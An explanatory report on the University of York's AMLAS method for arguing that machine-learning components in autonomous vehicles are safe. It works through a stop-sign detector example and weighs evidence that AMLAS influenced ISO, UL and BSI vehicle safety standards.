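# The influence of York's machine-learning assurance methods on automotive and AI safety standards

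## Safety cases, vehicle standards and what counts as influence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for arguing, with evidence, that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. Safety engineers at the University of York published it in February 2021. Between 2019 and 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the American body UL (originally Underwriters Laboratories) and the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued documents on the safety of automated vehicles and the AI inside them. Parts of these documents look much like York's work, which may have influenced them. It's also possible that engineers with similar training reached similar answers to the same problem, and standards committees leave few public records that would show which happened.

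### Software without a specification

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in those electronics. Engineers first list the hazardous events a system could cause and set a safety goal for each. They grade each goal from A to D according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Every requirement derived from a goal inherits its grade, and grade D requires the most rigour.

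Development then follows a "V". Engineers work down the left arm, refining the requirements step by step until they reach single units of code. They then work up the right arm, testing each level against the description they wrote for it. If all goes well, an assessor can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

A trained model breaks that chain because its developers replace the detailed specification with representative data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), York's journal account of AMLAS, explains this using a road-sign detector as its worked example. People label a large set of pictures, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like. One high-definition video frame holds over six million values, so no team can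 collect every picture the camera might deliver, and the data always fall short of a full specification.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had already examined how the standard's 2011 edition applied to machine learning. They doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, though partial rules are possible, such as discarding any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. They also examined the 34 techniques that the standard lists for single units of software. About 40% did not apply to machine-learning components, including a ban on using one variable name for several purposes. Others carried over, some after adaptation. For example, engineers can still inject faults into a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random. To address the remaining gap, Salay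 and colleagues recommended written specifications for training sets, measures of how well the data cover the possible inputs, and redundant detectors.

### The safety case and its notation

A developer who can't check code against a specification needs another way to justify confidence. York's method relies on the safety case, which engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence were using long before. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Here is an invented one in three lines:

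- Claim: the sign detector is safe enough for a shuttle bus on one fixed route, in daylight.
- Argument: the dangerous error is a missed stop sign; the detector seldom makes it, and the shuttle's map stops the bus at every junction anyway.
- Evidence: results on 20,000 test images that played no part in training, and logs of 500 junction stops with the detector switched off.

A reviewer can now challenge the argument by asking, for example, whether the test images included rain, or what happens if the council puts up a new stop sign and nobody updates the map.

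Real safety cases run to hundreds of claims, and the connections between them are hard to follow in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers devised in the early 1990s, shows these connections in a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit, publishes the current definition, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, the shuttle's main claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle, with two smaller goals beneath it, that the detector seldom misses a sign and that the map covers the misses. A parallelogram, the "strategy", explains why those two goals together support the main claim. Circles at the bottom, called "solutions", refer to the test results and the logs. The diagram includes daylight and the fixed route as context. An oval marked with the letter A contains the assumption that the map lists every junction, which the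 author deliberately leaves unsupported.

Engineers can turn an argument structure that has worked before into a reusable argument pattern by replacing its particulars with blanks in curly brackets. They can also mark a place in the diagram as an assurance claim point, and attach a separate argument for why a particular inference, assumption or item of evidence deserves confidence. SCSC warns that GSN only documents what somebody asserts, so none of this makes an argument sound.

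Safety cases don't depend on GSN. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simpler relative of GSN that does much the same job, and a safety case can also be written in plain text. A standard that requires a safety case therefore doesn't necessarily require York's notation. Such standards usually give little help with writing the case, too. SCSC gave the lack of guidance in standards on how to construct assurance cases as a reason for setting up a working group on them. AMLAS provides such guidance for machine learning.

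### Faults and functional insufficiencies

If the shuttle's camera cable works loose and the picture freezes, that is a fault, and ISO 26262 covers it. The draft of the next edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which ISO sent out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, still addresses malfunctioning behaviour and still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing has broken.

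Now suppose that the camera, cable and computer all work as designed, but the detector misses a stop sign behind a branch in low sun. The cause is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in the specification or in what the system can do. The specification may not have said that branches can hide part of a sign, or it may have said so and the detector still can't recognise a partly hidden one.

This second kind of problem is the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448. It applies to functions that depend on sensing the surroundings, at driving-automation levels from 1 (help with steering or speed) to 5 (no human driver anywhere). The introduction to ISO 21448 explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it. A sensing function, however, can cause harm while doing exactly what it was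 built to do. The introduction names machine learning in particular as an area where this matters, and a table there assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. The division is a little artificial, since ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault and separates the two because the countermeasures differ.

Whether a weakness matters also depends on the conditions in which the vehicle runs. A detector that fails in snow doesn't endanger a shuttle that never runs in snow. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate. The ODD limits the safety case, so the claim above about the shuttle holds only on its route and in daylight. For a machine-learning component, the ODD also indicates what the training and test data have to cover.

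### The other standards, and how committees write them

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. It covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle, meaning one that drives without human supervision.

BSI issued four specifications, PAS 1880 to PAS 1883, in 2020 and 2021. They cover control systems for automated vehicles, the safety of trials, the data that trial operators should keep for investigating incidents, and a vocabulary for describing an ODD.

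ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the group. It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in safety-related vehicle systems, and tailors or extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

ISO's members are national standards bodies, including BSI for the United Kingdom. All three ISO documents belong to its subcommittee on vehicle electronics, and ISO lists that subcommittee's Working Group 14 as responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. National committees follow the work, and the British committee for BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the identical British edition of ISO 21448, is AUE/32.

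ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a rulebook, and its latest edition, ISO/IEC (2026), sets out who may join a working group. National bodies and some outside organisations appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity, so a York academic whom BSI nominates speaks for neither York nor Britain. People who aren't on the register may take part only as guests, at up to two meetings. The group works by consensus, which the rulebook, following a 2004 guide, defines as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest; it "need not imply unanimity". A full International Standard then needs two thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

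A publicly available specification (PAS) is easier to approve than a full standard because it needs only a simple majority. An ISO committee can issue one to meet an urgent market need, but within six years ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019. ISO/PAS 8800 also seems to be on its way to becoming a full standard, since ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a project for one on 7 October 2026.

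A BSI PAS has little in common with an ISO PAS beyond the name. An outside organisation sponsors it, and a steering group shapes it. The group has eight to twelve active participants according to BSI's *Developing a PAS*, or ten to fifteen according to BSI's *PAS Process Infographic*. A wider review panel comments on the draft. BSI's *PAS 0:2022* (2022), which sets the rules for the whole process, also provides for a technical author. With a small steering group and a designated author, one person's background probably influences the document more than it would at ISO.

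Where an idea appears in a document also matters. Anyone who claims conformity must follow the normative text, while informative text only explains or gives examples. In the GSN standard, the definition of the symbols is normative and the advice on writing good arguments is informative. Every annex in ISO/PAS 8800 is informative, including the one with an example argument structure for an AI system, so a developer can ignore that annex and still conform.

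### Telling influence from resemblance

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they are mainly useful for ruling out influence. A standard from 2020 cannot have drawn on a method that York published in 2021, though its drafters may have known York's earlier papers or heard the ideas at a conference. If York's method was published first, the drafters could have borrowed from it, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

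If a York researcher sat in the working group, York's ideas had a way into the standard. But membership lists don't record who proposed which clause, and under consensus rules no single expert could have got a clause adopted alone. Participants may remember details the lists omit, such as who brought a diagram to which meeting. They also tend to remember their own contributions best, so an account is stronger evidence if it comes from someone outside York or is supported by a document.

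A citation proves that the drafters knew of a work and thought it worth listing, but not that the work changed the text, especially if the bibliography is long. A missing citation is even weaker evidence about a work's influence. ISO/IEC state that a standard's content may come from journal articles, among other sources, and that permission to reuse such material is often given without a written agreement.

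Textual resemblance is the evidence that needs the most care, because two documents may draw on the same earlier source. For example, York's method requires developers to write down requirements for their training data, but Salay and colleagues recommended much the same thing in 2017, more than three years before AMLAS appeared. Finding such a rule in a later standard therefore doesn't point to York in particular. The same is true of the V model, the safety case and GSN, which are all in general use. Resemblance is stronger evidence when the shared feature is one that nobody would arrive at by default, such as an unusual term or the same stages with the same boundaries between them.

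Joint use means that engineers have applied York's method and a standard to the same system. It is good evidence that the two are compatible, but it doesn't indicate whether York helped write the standard, since engineers can combine documents whose drafters never met.

Omissions are harder to interpret because the committee's discussion seldom becomes public. BSI posted the scope of the original proposal for ISO's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence* on a public site, and ISO sells the finished text. ISO committees must respond to every comment on a draft, but those responses circulate among committee members and national bodies. BSI's own process has a similar tension, and its *Guide to participating in the development of a PAS* includes a common question about how the work can be both transparent and confidential. If a York idea is missing from a standard, the committee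 may have voted it down, thought it too detailed, left it to another standard, or never heard of it.

The verdicts on each element of York's method therefore have to be narrow. A committee *adopted* an element if the standard contains it in the same role and something on record connects it to York. Without that connection, there is only a match. The committee *reframed* an element if there is the same kind of connection but the standard changes the element's name, scope or force, for example by turning a step for one component into a duty for a whole vehicle, or a required step into an informative example. An element is *left out* if the standard has no counterpart to it, whatever the reason. *Rejected* applies only if a document or participant has put on record that the committee considered the element and turned it down, and why.

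## How York's method builds a safety case for a machine-learning component

AMLAS consists of a process and a set of argument patterns that engineers fill in as they work through it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers carry out a few activities, document the results and use the documents to complete a pattern written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Together, the completed arguments form a safety case for one machine-learning component.

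Each document has a letter that marks where it belongs in the patterns. The log of training decisions, for example, is document U, and three claims about the training refer to it. Paterson and colleagues reviewed earlier safety-case templates for machine learning and found that none gave guidance on linking the argument to development work. They present this link as what AMLAS adds, so it is a feature to look for in later standards. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page describes York's prototype Microsoft Visio tool, which assembles the safety case as engineers enter each document.

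The table follows the 2025 account by Paterson and colleagues. Each stage also starts with a blank argument pattern and ends with a completed one.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
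| Requirements | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the environment and system | Safety requirements for the model; validation results | The model, as developed, satisfies the component's safety requirements |
| Data management | Safety requirements for the model | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how engineers produced them; validation results | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient |
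| Model learning | Safety requirements for the model; development data; internal test data | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| Verification | Safety requirements for the model; the model; verification data | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model satisfies the requirement in question (one argument per requirement) |
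| Deployment | The model; descriptions of the environment and system; specification of the hardware and software it will run on | Log of deployment assumptions; report on the platform; integration test plan and results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once deployed in the system |

The scoping argument has two parts, one about developing the component and one about deploying it. The development part starts with the requirements argument, with the verification arguments beneath it. The data and learning arguments attach from the side at assurance claim points. Good data and careful training are reasons to trust the test results, but they don't themselves show that the model meets its requirements.

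Engineers are supposed to build the safety case alongside development and return to earlier steps when something fails. If verification shows that the model breaks a requirement in some conditions, they may need to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

### Hazards come from the whole vehicle

Paterson and colleagues take their road-sign detector through all six stages, with figures that illustrate the method and don't describe a real product.

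A missed stop sign is dangerous only because the vehicle may then enter a junction at speed, and nobody can identify that danger by examining the detector alone. AMLAS therefore starts from safety requirements that a system-level process has already produced. York's own method for that level is SACE, and its current version is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

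SACE has eight stages. Engineers first define where and how the system will operate, including an "operational domain model", a more general name for an ODD. They then identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept" that specifies how the system will avoid or handle them. They derive safety requirements from this concept and design the system to meet them. Next they look for dangerous failures that the design could introduce. The last two stages cover what happens when the system leaves its operating domain and how engineers verify the whole system. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) places the handover to AMLAS in the design stage, where machine-learning components go through AMLAS and other components go through conventional processes.

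Engineers can look for possible failures by going through a design with a list of guidewords. For a perception component, "less" can mean that it detects fewer objects than are present, and "other than" can mean that it classifies one kind of object as another. The SACE guidance also suggests "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. Engineers applying these guidewords to the sign detector would consider a missed stop sign, an advertising board classified as a stop sign, and a sign detected only some of the time.

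SACE covers only the development of a single system, and it assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means. AMLAS doesn't depend on SACE, and Paterson and colleagues name ISO 21448 as another document that can supply the wider view. Whichever process engineers use, the AMLAS scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that the process identified the component's safety requirements correctly. If the process missed a hazard, the vehicle could be unsafe even though the AMLAS argument is complete.

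### Scoping: from a missed sign to a percentage of frames

In the scoping stage, engineers first work out which system safety requirements fall to the component, and then they complete the argument pattern. They write the component's requirements without reference to machine learning. They also take the rest of the system into account, since a backup that doesn't use machine learning may reduce what the component has to achieve.

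For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start with the acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs expected over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They give no figures for this step, but suppose a vehicle passes 8,000 stop signs every 10,000 miles and one miss over that distance is acceptable. The vehicle could then miss 1 sign in 8,000.

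The camera sees each sign in many frames, however, so the vehicle has several chances to notice it. Engineers therefore need to know the frame rate and how the vehicle's decision component combines results from different frames. They also need the maximum speed and the worst-case braking performance, which determine how far away the vehicle must recognise the sign. From these considerations Paterson and colleagues derive three safety requirements:

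- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the 95%. At 30 miles per hour and an assumed camera rate of 30 frames per second, the vehicle covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames, and SR1 lets the detector miss the sign in nine of them. SR2 allows a false stop sign about every three seconds. A vehicle that braked for each one would be undriveable, so these figures are acceptable only if the decision component waits for several detections before it acts.

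### Requirements on the model

The component's requirements are about signs and metres, but a model produces boxes and labels on an image. In the requirements stage, engineers translate the component's requirements into requirements for the model, validate the translation and complete the argument. The model's requirements must include at least performance requirements, which set a measurable threshold, and robustness requirements, which define the range of conditions in which the model must keep meeting that threshold.

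Paterson and colleagues set the performance requirement, MLR1, as a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Mean average precision is a common score for object detectors that combines precision (the share of reported signs that are real) with recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. Engineers measure this overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover.

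The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the model also meets MLR1 across a set of conditions:

- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high
- four categories of glare (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60)
- normal, bright or dark surroundings
- signs with 0%, 10% or 50% of their surface hidden
- signs with no damage, minor damage or severe damage

This is a short list, but it already gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

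Engineers validate the translation of the component's requirements into requirements for the model through expert review, or by simulating a system that meets the model's requirements and checking whether it behaves safely. The argument pattern includes the claims that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements and that the model satisfies its own requirements.

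The translation is the weakest part of the example. SR1 and SR2 limit missed signs and false alarms separately, but a single score can stay the same while missed signs go up and false alarms go down. Hawkins and colleagues had warned in the AMLAS guidance against relying too much on one measure. Paterson and colleagues also sketch a justification for SR3 in which they would show that a box overlap poor enough to violate the model's requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the converse, that any position error over 1.2 metres also produces an overlap the model's requirement rules out. Otherwise a model could pass MLR1 and still misplace signs by more than 1.2 metres.

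### Data requirements take the place of a specification

Because the data do much of the work of a specification, AMLAS has engineers write requirements for the data as well. In the data management stage, they define these requirements and justify them, produce the data, check the data against the requirements, and complete the argument. The requirements cover four properties that York researchers had set out in an earlier survey. In the stop-sign example, they work out as follows:

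- Relevance is how well the data match the vehicle and its surroundings. Images have to be representative of what the vehicle's camera will record (DR1), and the signs in them have to be signs found on UK roads (DR2). The example's images come from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. They also come from Germany, so engineers have to remove signs that don't apply in the UK.
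- Accuracy is mainly about the labels here. Each box has to contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3). The people drawing the boxes receive training, and engineers check a random sample of their work.
- Balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind of sign. The requirement is an equal number for every sign in the Highway Code (DR4). Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so engineers merge them into one class, and they discard some of the many speed-limit signs.
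- Completeness is about covering the conditions in the robustness requirement. The data have to include every viable combination of them (DR5). There are too few images with heavy rain, and engineers add synthetic ones.

These results show how much judgement the stage involves. For example, merging the wildlife signs doesn't satisfy DR4 as written. The 2021 guidance allows engineers to accept such a discrepancy if they record a justification, which a reviewer can then challenge.

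The scale of the completeness requirement is also a problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, and expect engineers to find the gaps and explain why they don't undermine safety.

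The engineers produce three data sets that meet these requirements. Developers train and tune the model on the development data, and compare candidate models on the internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keeps them hidden from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model's errors on particular images without fixing the general weakness. McDermid and colleagues describe testing on unseen data as established practice in machine learning, so a standard could require it without having taken the idea from York. A standard that included the four properties together, each with its own requirements and evidence, would be stronger evidence of York's influence.

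The data argument has two branches. The first supports the claim that the data requirements are good enough to make a suitable model possible, and the second supports the claim that the data meet those requirements. The first claim is deliberately modest, since Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone can't guarantee a safe model.

### Training and verifying the model

In the model learning stage, developers create candidate models and test them on the internal test data. They record each important decision, and their reasons for it, in the development log. They also complete the argument, which has to show that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate, and that the chosen model passed the internal tests.

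In the example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used object detector. They start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because they expect the two vehicles to see similar scenes. Training is partly random, so repeated runs produce different models, and several meet the safety requirements. The developers plot missed signs against false detections and choose a model that no other candidate beats on one error without doing worse on the other. More than one model may qualify, so they must also consider which error matters more for the vehicle and record the reasons for their choice.

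Verification consists of checking the model and completing the argument. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement on the model at least once, by testing or by mathematical proof. The verification data don't need to be balanced or complete, and are chosen to include many difficult cases. For the stop-sign detector, these include partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

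Paterson and colleagues then look more closely at fog. They describe using a tool called DeepCert to add increasing amounts of simulated fog to the images, on a scale where 0 means none. In their illustrative plot, the model's score falls below the required 0.90 once the amount of fog exceeds 0.5. If the vehicle will normally drive in less fog than that, the engineers can argue that the model is robust enough.

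Someone still has to work out what 0.5 means on a real road. Hawkins and colleagues likewise say that mathematical proofs in general are of little use until engineers translate the permitted disturbance into something meaningful. The proof also covers only the images in the verification set. It can show that a certain amount of simulated fog won't change the model's answer on those images, but the model might respond differently on another image, and real fog may not look like the simulation.

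### Deployment

A model that passes its tests on the developers' computers may behave differently in a vehicle. In the deployment stage, engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, and check the actual platform against them. They then test the component after integration and complete the argument.

In the example, the vehicle has the expected hardware but needs a lighter software library. The developers trained the model with TensorFlow, but the vehicle runs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision. This may make the detector worse, so engineers repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware to check that the component still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

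The argument also has to cover the vehicle's service life. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online and offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it runs, so that the vehicle can switch to another component or mode if performance drops. In offline monitoring, people look for wider changes that could make the safety requirements out of date. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, for example, its developers discovered that the model could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. They hadn't identified this hazard during design, so they had to go back to the hazard analysis.

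In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues built this stage around tests in a set of operating scenarios and a log of the errors engineers expect from the component. The 2025 account replaces these with the log of deployment assumptions and the platform check. A standard from before 2025 may resemble one version more than the other, so a comparison has to use the version its drafters could have seen.

### When one cause spoils every frame

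The scoping stage relied on the vehicle having several chances to detect each sign. Suppose the decision component uses three consecutive frames, at the last point where the vehicle can still stop comfortably, and overlooks the sign only if the detector misses it in all three. Suppose also that the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, the most that SR1 allows. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000, which equals the invented target from the scoping stage.

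But fog doesn't clear between one frame and the next. If fog causes every miss and always spoils all three frames together, the vehicle misses one sign in 20, which is 400 times the target rate, even though the detector's error rate per frame is still 5%.

A less extreme case isn't much better. If 5% of approaches are foggy, and the detector misses 90% of frames in fog and 0.5% otherwise, it again misses about 5% of frames overall. Even if the misses within each kind of weather are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.05 × 0.9³, or 0.036, so the vehicle overlooks roughly one sign in 27.

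An example in the AMLAS guidance has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required 80% accuracy in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors at 80% accuracy, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time rather than 20%. If the errors all occur together, it would still be wrong 20% of the time. The example doesn't include the condition that errors be independent. In another example, the system ignores brief gaps in detecting a pedestrian it has already seen, which can't help if fog hides the pedestrian from the start.

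Hawkins and colleagues explain the underlying problem more clearly in the SACE guidance. They write that identical components with the same inputs will fail in the same way, so redundancy helps only if the components differ. They also expect engineers to look for common causes of failure throughout development. Running three consecutive frames through one model is very close to running three identical components on the same input.

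If a safety case relies on several frames, engineers therefore have to state how often the detector misses the same sign repeatedly, and in what conditions. A detector could satisfy SR1 on average and still miss the same one sign in 20 in every frame. A requirement per sign, such as at most one missed sign in 8,000 approaches, would rule this out. If the argument assumes that misses are independent between frames, engineers should state that assumption and give evidence for it. None of the six patterns has a claim specifically about repeated misses, but engineers could add one to the robustness part of the requirements argument.

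The evidence would have to come from video of whole approaches, with separate results for conditions such as fog and glare. Since the verification data contain extra difficult cases, engineers would also need to weight those results by how often each condition occurs in the ODD. With no failures in *n* independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 8,000 would therefore take around 24,000 separate approaches without an overlooked sign. At 180 frames per approach, a set of 24,000 frames covers only about 133 approaches.

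If the results in fog are poor, engineers can exclude fog from the ODD, provided the vehicle can recognise fog and respond safely. They can also add a source of information that fog doesn't affect, such as a map of stop signs. The safety case then needs evidence that the map is accurate, especially where fog is common.

### What AMLAS leaves open

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model before deployment on examples with known answers. The sign detector is a typical case. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with these models rather than generative ones such as large language models.

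The 2021 guidance suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, might also benefit from AMLAS. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, also at York, found that AMLAS didn't apply directly and adapted it, using a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. They kept the scoping stage the same, but in the data stage they replaced the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, because the model generates its experience as it acts. The four data properties still applied, but to things like how faithfully a simulator reproduces the real world.

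Even for supervised learning, Paterson and colleagues list three open questions, and the stop-sign example raises all three. The first is how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements. The example's single score of 0.90 is hard to connect to missed signs and distances in metres. The second is how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective. An equal number of images for every sign is easy to check, but it isn't obvious why a vehicle needs as many pictures of wildlife warnings as of stop signs. The third is how to monitor a component so that its requirements and test results stay valid throughout its life. A monitor for the sign detector would have to detect missed signs without information about where the signs are, unless it had another source such as a map.

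AMLAS also lacks a scale for how much evidence is enough. ISO 26262 has grades A to D, whereas the AMLAS guidance says only that the independence of verification, for example, should be proportionate to how critical the model is. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that York's approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed for the safety case". Two engineering teams could therefore follow all six stages for the same detector, one with 1,000 verification images and the other with a million, and an assessor couldn't use AMLAS to determine what number between the two is enough.

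## Publication dates and shared earlier work

York published AMLAS in February 2021. ISO, BSI and UL had each issued the first edition of a related standard by then, so those editions cannot have drawn on AMLAS, though later ones could have. BSI's PAS 1881 has had three editions: *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles* (2022) and *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026).

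| Date | Document | Was AMLAS available? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ISO/PAS 21448 (since withdrawn) | No | ISO |
| 29 February 2020 | PAS 1881, first edition | No | BSI |
| April 2020 | UL 4600, first edition | No | UL |
| February 2021 | AMLAS | – | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 15 March 2022 | UL 4600, second edition (since replaced) | Yes | UL |
| April 2022 | PAS 1881, second edition | Yes | BSI |
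| 30 June 2022 | ISO 21448, the full standard | Yes | ISO |
| 13 December 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 (marked for revision in February 2026) | Yes | ISO |
| 2026 | PAS 1881, third edition | Yes | BSI |

AMLAS came out before the 2022 editions, but that is weak evidence that it influenced them. The second edition of UL 4600 followed AMLAS by 13 months, and ISO 21448 followed it by 16. Committee members need part of that time to comment and vote, so the drafters probably had only a few months to absorb a new method. The changes listed for the second edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), include the requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking, but don't mention machine learning. BSI attributes its 2022 revision of PAS 1881 to experience from recent trials and comments from stakeholders. The ISO/PAS 8800 drafters had much longer, since a late ISO draft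 is dated 6 August 2024, three and a half years after AMLAS.

The publication dates rule out only AMLAS itself as an influence on the first editions of the standards. York researchers had been publishing on safety arguments since the 1990s and on machine learning since at least 2003, and the standards' drafters could have read that work.

### Patterns and assurance claim points

Tim Kelly developed argument patterns at York in the 1990s as an extension of GSN. They had been in use for about two decades when ISO/PAS 21448 appeared, so a committee member with a background in safety engineering could have known them without any contact with York.

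Assurance claim points are newer and less widely known. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) introduced them in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. Engineers tended to put anything that might be relevant to safety into one argument, which became long and hard to review. The four researchers, two from York and two from the University of Virginia, proposed splitting it into a safety argument and separate confidence arguments. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the system deals with them, while the confidence arguments give the reasons for believing each step. Assurance claim points, drawn as black rectangles on the lines of the diagram, link the two.

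Suppose the shuttle bus has two known hazards: it may miss a stop sign and enter a junction, or it may brake hard for a sign that isn't there. The safety argument is that the shuttle is acceptably safe because engineers have dealt with both. It refers to a list of hazards as context and to test results as evidence. Each of these steps needs its own confidence argument:

- The inference: is it enough to deal with the two hazards separately? Making the detector more sensitive would reduce missed signs but might cause more false alarms.
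- The context: is the list of hazards complete? Its writers may have forgotten about passengers who are standing up.
- The evidence: can the test results be trusted? The testers may have tested an older version of the software.

A confidence argument sets out the reasons to believe the step, what remains uncertain, and why that uncertainty is tolerable. In one of the 2011 examples, nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, so the claim that the program always returns a value has a gap. Engineers then have to ask how likely such an analysis would be to find an infinite loop.

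AMLAS attaches its data and learning arguments at assurance claim points, and ISO/PAS 8800 later used assurance claim points in its example argument. The idea of justifying evidence is much older than 2011, but the term "assurance claim point" and its black rectangle symbol are specific enough to trace.

### The papers that connect York and Bosch

Engineers at the German supplier Bosch were writing safety arguments for machine learning in York's notation before they published with York's safety researchers. In 2017 Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and their colleague C. Heinzemann outlined an argument for a camera-based object detector in a self-driving car. They treated the detector's specification as a contract, in which the detector guarantees a level of performance as long as stated assumptions hold. One assumption might be that the camera has enough resolution to show a person 100 metres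 away. The guarantee might set the distance at which the detector must find people and the permitted limits for position error, missed detections and false detections. The AMLAS requirements for stop signs have almost the same form.

The rest of the 2017 argument is arranged by the possible causes of functional insufficiencies. The training data may not reflect the roads where the car will drive, or the roads may change after training. The detector may give a different answer after a tiny change to an image. It may also behave differently on the car's computer than on the one used for training, or fail when a manufacturer mounts the camera at a new height. AMLAS covers most of the same problems but is arranged by stage of development. The three engineers referred to the then-unfinished ISO work that became ISO/PAS 21448, so the researchers were also drawing on the committee's ideas.

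York joined this work in 2019, when its researchers Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins co-wrote *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* with Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues. Burton listed both Bosch and York as affiliations. The paper adapts a pattern that York researchers had written for medical diagnosis systems. York had been working on the subject since at least 2003, when Kurd and Kelly published a paper on safety criteria for neural networks, which the 2019 paper also cites.

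Their pattern has six assurance claim points. Two concern the whole system: whether the assumptions about the operational design domain and the other components are valid, and whether the model's required performance is enough for the system to be safe. The other four concern model choice and training, the training data, the test data, and the test results. Those four reappear in the model learning, data management and verification stages of AMLAS. AMLAS deals with the system-level questions mainly in its scoping and requirements stages.

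Burton and colleagues also wrote down what a test result has to show. In simplified form:

E(s) > T ⇒ P(G | A) > C

Here s is the set of test images, E(s) is the model's score on them, and T is the pass mark. P(G | A) is the probability that the model keeps its guarantee G when the assumptions A hold, and C is the probability that safety requires. Running the test establishes only the left-hand side. To justify the arrow, engineers need evidence that:

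- the test images can reveal the faults that matter
- the images represent what the camera will see in use
- a score above T really does go with safe performance
- the result extends to images that nobody tested

The researchers then looked at whether ordinary test images can reveal faults. They trained a neural network to detect pedestrians and searched for parts of it that responded mainly to the lower body. On 383 street images from Munich, the parts they selected responded to the lower body about 80% to 85% of the time. When they masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian, the figure fell to between 5% and 25%. A count of missed and false detections wouldn't have shown what the network was responding to. A test set with few people standing behind parked cars might therefore give a good score to a detector that depends too much on seeing legs.

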